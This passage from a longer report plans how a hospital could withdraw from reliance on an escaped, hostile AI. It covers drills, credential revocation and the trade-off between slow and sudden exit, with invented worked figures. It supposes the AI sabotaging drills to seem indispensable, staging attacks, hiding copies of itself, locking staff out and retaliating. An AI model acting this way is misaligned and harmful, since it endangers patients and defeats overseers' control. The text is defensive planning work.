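An AI that maintains a network will notice when its connection drops, and it may learn of a drill in advance from staff calendars or email. A hostile AI could then leave a job half finished the night before, so that the drill went badly and defenders decided they could not manage without the AI. It could also put everything in order beforehand so that the drill went smoothly, and the hospital might then stop paying for a replacement it seemed not to need.

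Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing test dates at random and keeping them off any computer the AI can read. They can also run the same test on an isolated copy of the system. If the real system does much worse than the copy, they should look for the reason. It may be innocent, since a copy never has as many users or as much traffic.

The AI also remains free during the drill, because the hospital has only stopped using its help. If the AI is secretly behind the attacks it protects the hospital from, it can launch more of them that day. In the earlier example of such attacks, the monthly loss measured in a drill would be 10 or more, although the loss after a real shutdown would be only 4. Defenders who suspect this should ask whoever is containing the AI to cut its internet access during a drill and see whether the attacks continue. Even then, the AI could have scheduled attacks in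 advance, so the result from a single day proves little.

Staff can distort a drill without meaning to. If managers announce one for a Tuesday morning, the best engineers will be at their desks with the manuals open, and the ward will have called in extra nurses. A function that takes four hours to restore then may take eleven at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The hospital should announce its first drills, because surprising untrained people is dangerous, and hold some later ones without warning. If it can't risk a surprise on the wards, it can still phone its engineers at night and time how long they take to log in.

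Short drills don't reveal failures that take weeks to develop. Suppose the AI maintains 100 machines, each of which stops working if it goes 60 days without maintenance, and their due dates are spread evenly. Without the AI, about three machines would stop during a two-day drill, but 50 would stop within 30 days and all 100 within 60. Staff who easily handled three failures might conclude that they could handle a shutdown of the AI. The Afghan air force could probably have passed a weekend test without its contractors, because most of its working aircraft would have stayed fit to fly for two days.

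Few hospitals could safely go without the AI for 60 days as a test. They can instead leave an isolated copy of their computer systems without maintenance for months, or move the copy's clock forward to see which licences and security certificates run out. They can also go through the AI's record of its work and ask what would have happened if it hadn't done each job, though a hostile AI may have left some jobs out.

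Rare dangers cause a similar problem. If criminals seriously attack the hospital about once a month on average, there is roughly a 94% chance that no attack will happen during a two-day drill, so a hospital with no working defences would pass nearly every time. The hospital should hire testers to attack the network during the drill, with the same care as in any other live exercise.

The way defenders score a drill can also hide dependence. When the United States was handing over security to Afghan forces, the highest rating it recorded for them was "independent with advisors". SIGAR calls this a complete disconnect from the stated goal of a force that could sustain itself. A hospital would hide its dependence in the same way if it let engineers phone the AI "only for difficult questions" during a drill and then recorded a success.

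### The order of leaving

Defenders who know roughly what they would lose can start to withdraw, and they should begin by adding no new uses of the AI. Each function the hospital adds during the withdrawal makes it take longer. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure, makes a similar argument about ordinary commercial AI. It argues that as AI takes over people's work, people have fewer chances to step in or reverse course, so operators should add safeguards before reversing becomes prohibitively difficult. As a historical warning, it points to utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper does not measure how fast reversing gets harder. If most of the increase comes late, as in the earlier worked example, a freeze on new reliance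 helps most when it starts early, while it still seems unnecessary.

Next, engineers secure keys and backups, before anyone does anything that the AI might take as a sign of departure. They create administrator accounts that the AI cannot use, store copies of essential data offline, and test that they can restore from those copies. They can't yet take away every key the AI holds, because a filter that can't decrypt traffic stops working. Until the final day, they leave the AI only the access that each job needs. A hospital that skipped this step could build a working replacement and then find that the AI had locked everyone out of the building's network.

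Then defenders build the replacements, which takes longest. They have to let people do the work before those people are as good at it as the AI. In Afghanistan, American troops often led missions or filled gaps because they were far more effective, and SIGAR found that this deprived Afghan forces of experience fighting on their own. Training for the A-29 attack aircraft went better. From 2015, American instructors trained Afghan crews in Georgia, then continued teaching them in Afghanistan on three-year tours, while most Americans stayed for one year. By 2018 the pilots were hitting their targets 88% of the time. The Pentagon then ended all training of Afghan pilots in the United States because Afghans were disappearing from a language course in Texas. Someone should be responsible for protecting the replacement from decisions like this, which are made for reasons unrelated to whether it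 works.

As replacements become ready, defenders move functions over to them, usually starting with the most vital. If the AI leaves or turns on them halfway through, they will then have lost only the less important half. There can be exceptions. Suppose losing the AI's help would cost the pharmacy 6 a month and the laboratory 3, and that engineers need three months to move the pharmacy but only one to move the laboratory. The hospital's exposure is what the AI could take away, added up over the months in which it could do so:

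| Order | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy first | 6 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 30 |
| Laboratory first | 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27 |

The laboratory can go first because moving it first delays the pharmacy by only a month. The difference is small, though, and a hospital that doubts its estimates should start with whatever could kill patients. The hospital should keep the old service available for a short time after each move, in case the new one fails.

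On the last day, engineers revoke all the AI's credentials and block its connections at the same time, because one forgotten account would let it back in. Extra staff should stay on for at least a couple of months to catch slow failures that no drill revealed.

This ends the hospital's reliance on the AI, but the AI may still be running. Colgan and colleagues, in a paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI. They would first have to find the machines. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. If the company concerned did not cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Defenders should therefore expect the AI to be able to retaliate after they stop relying on it, and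 should keep the security team in place after the new filter is working.

Colgan and colleagues also find that current American policy proposals for stopping such systems concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision, which includes preparing users to lose the service. If this reading of the proposals is right, a hospital can't count on a kill-switch law to make it, or the companies it depends on, prepare.

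### Leaving slowly or all at once

A slow exit keeps services going while replacements come in, but it gives the AI weeks to notice and respond. It could hide copies of itself, damage the replacements or persuade doctors that the plan would kill their patients. A sudden exit denies it that time, but every function without a replacement fails on the same day.

The right speed depends partly on what kind of AI it is. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs by their capability and by their entrenchment, meaning how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure:

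| | Little entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| More capable | Has just escaped and still needs hardware that defenders can identify | Resists control, prepares countermeasures and may hold money or other assets |
| Less capable | Resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | Many simple agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and personal devices |

He says defenders have only a short time to act against a capable, newly escaped AI, because it will soon have backup hardware. Almost nobody depends on it yet, so they have little reason to withdraw slowly. Accepting its help during that time would move it towards the more dangerous cell on the right.

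However, entrenchment can mean either that an AI is hard to remove or that people depend on it. The swarm of simple agents is hard to remove because it is everywhere, though perhaps nobody depends on it. A filter that a hospital can't do without might run on one machine that anyone could unplug. A slow withdrawal makes sense for the filter, but it would only help the swarm spread.

An invented example shows the trade-off between the two dangers. Defenders can shut an AI down whenever they choose, but without it they lose 10 units a month. Their engineers can replace the vital functions in two months, which cuts the loss to 4 units a month, and the rest in four more months. While the AI stays on, it does 2 units of harm a month. A surprise shutdown leaves it no time to react, but if it discovers the plan, it does 80 units of damage before the engineers can stop it. In this example, any discovery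 comes halfway through the preparations.

If the defenders shut it down today, they lose 10 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 36. If they first replace the vital functions and the AI never finds out, they lose 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20. If they replace everything first, they lose only 2 × 6 = 12. Discovery raises the last two totals to 108 and 98. The average losses are then:

| Monthly chance of discovery | Shut down today | Replace vital functions, then shut down | Replace everything, then shut down |
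|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 22 | 17 |
| 5% | 36 | 29 | 35 |
| 10% | 36 | 37 | 52 |

The slow exit is best only if the defenders can keep the plan secret for six months, which is hard when the AI runs the network they would use to discuss it. If the risk of discovery is 5% a month, they should prepare for the worst losses and then leave suddenly, and if it is 10%, they may as well leave immediately.

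Securing keys and backups can make preparing first better than leaving at once. If offline copies cut the damage from 80 to 20, then even at 10% a month the loss is about 25 for both ways of preparing, against 36 for leaving at once. Defenders who have secured their backups can take longer over everything else, but they should still be ready to cut the AI off within minutes if it seems to have found out about the withdrawal. The example leaves out any catastrophe the AI might cause in the extra months, which could outweigh all of these figures.

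Ukraine gets about half of its electricity from Soviet-designed reactors, and it slowly stopped buying their fuel from Russia, a supplier that became openly hostile. In 2005, the South Ukraine power plant loaded six test assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) from the American company Westinghouse. In 2012, engineers there found damage to Westinghouse assemblies, and Ukraine stopped loading them until the company had strengthened the design. Ukraine expanded its orders after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

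When Russia launched its full invasion in February 2022, six of Ukraine's 15 reactors were using some Westinghouse fuel. That June, Energoatom, the state company that runs the reactors, agreed to buy all its fuel from Westinghouse. Two reactors of a smaller type needed a different fuel assembly, which only Russia made at the time, and the first of them received Westinghouse fuel in September 2023. It had taken 18 years to get from the first test of Westinghouse fuel to its use in the last type of reactor. Most of that time passed before Ukraine urgently needed a replacement, so when the new fuel failed in 2012, Ukraine could go back to Russian fuel while Westinghouse fixed the fault.

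Ukraine had an advantage that a hospital would lack. A reactor runs for about a year between refuellings, and fuel keeps well in storage, so a country can stop buying fuel and still have power for some time. A hospital can't stockpile future updates to its security filter. Russia also knew about the change of supplier for years and could do little to stop it, whereas an AI inside a hospital's network might be able to sabotage its rival. The case is good evidence that defenders can leave a hostile supplier without losing the service if they start many years early, but an escaped AI is unlikely to give them that long.

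### Replacing the AI with another AI

The quickest replacement for an AI will often be another AI. A commercial model might take over the hospital's filter in days, while the hospital's engineers would need months. This would be better than relying on a hostile AI.

But if the company raised its price or withdrew the product, hospital staff would still be unable to run the filter themselves. The company could also refuse to help at a bad moment, as commercial providers did when Hugging Face's responders needed them. And if the new AI takes over code that the escaped AI wrote, it may keep that code running for years without anyone at the hospital learning how it works.

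The Pentagon gave up the Mi-17 helicopter for Afghanistan because Russia had invaded Crimea and parts were becoming hard to get. The Afghans no longer depended on Russian parts, but they came to depend on American mechanics, who then left. Ukraine has also replaced one main supplier of nuclear fuel with another. It is far safer with Westinghouse, but it would again need years to qualify a third company's fuel.

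A second AI could be the same as the first, or depend on it. The company might have built its product on the model that escaped, or its engineers might secretly be relying on the escaped AI's help. The hospital should ask which model the product uses, who maintains it and where it runs, and should test it on faults planted by hospital staff.

Drills can show how much dependence remains. If the hospital switches off the old AI and the new one takes over smoothly, the hospital has learned only that it can change suppliers. It should also hold drills with both switched off. If it can manage by hand for three weeks and bring in a third supplier in two, it could lose either AI, or both, without having to give in to anyone's demands. If it can manage by hand for only three days, it still depends on AI companies, though no longer on a hostile AI.

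A hospital under pressure may reasonably depend on a company for a while, since ending its dependence on a hostile AI is more urgent. It should set a date by which its own staff must be able to run the vital functions.
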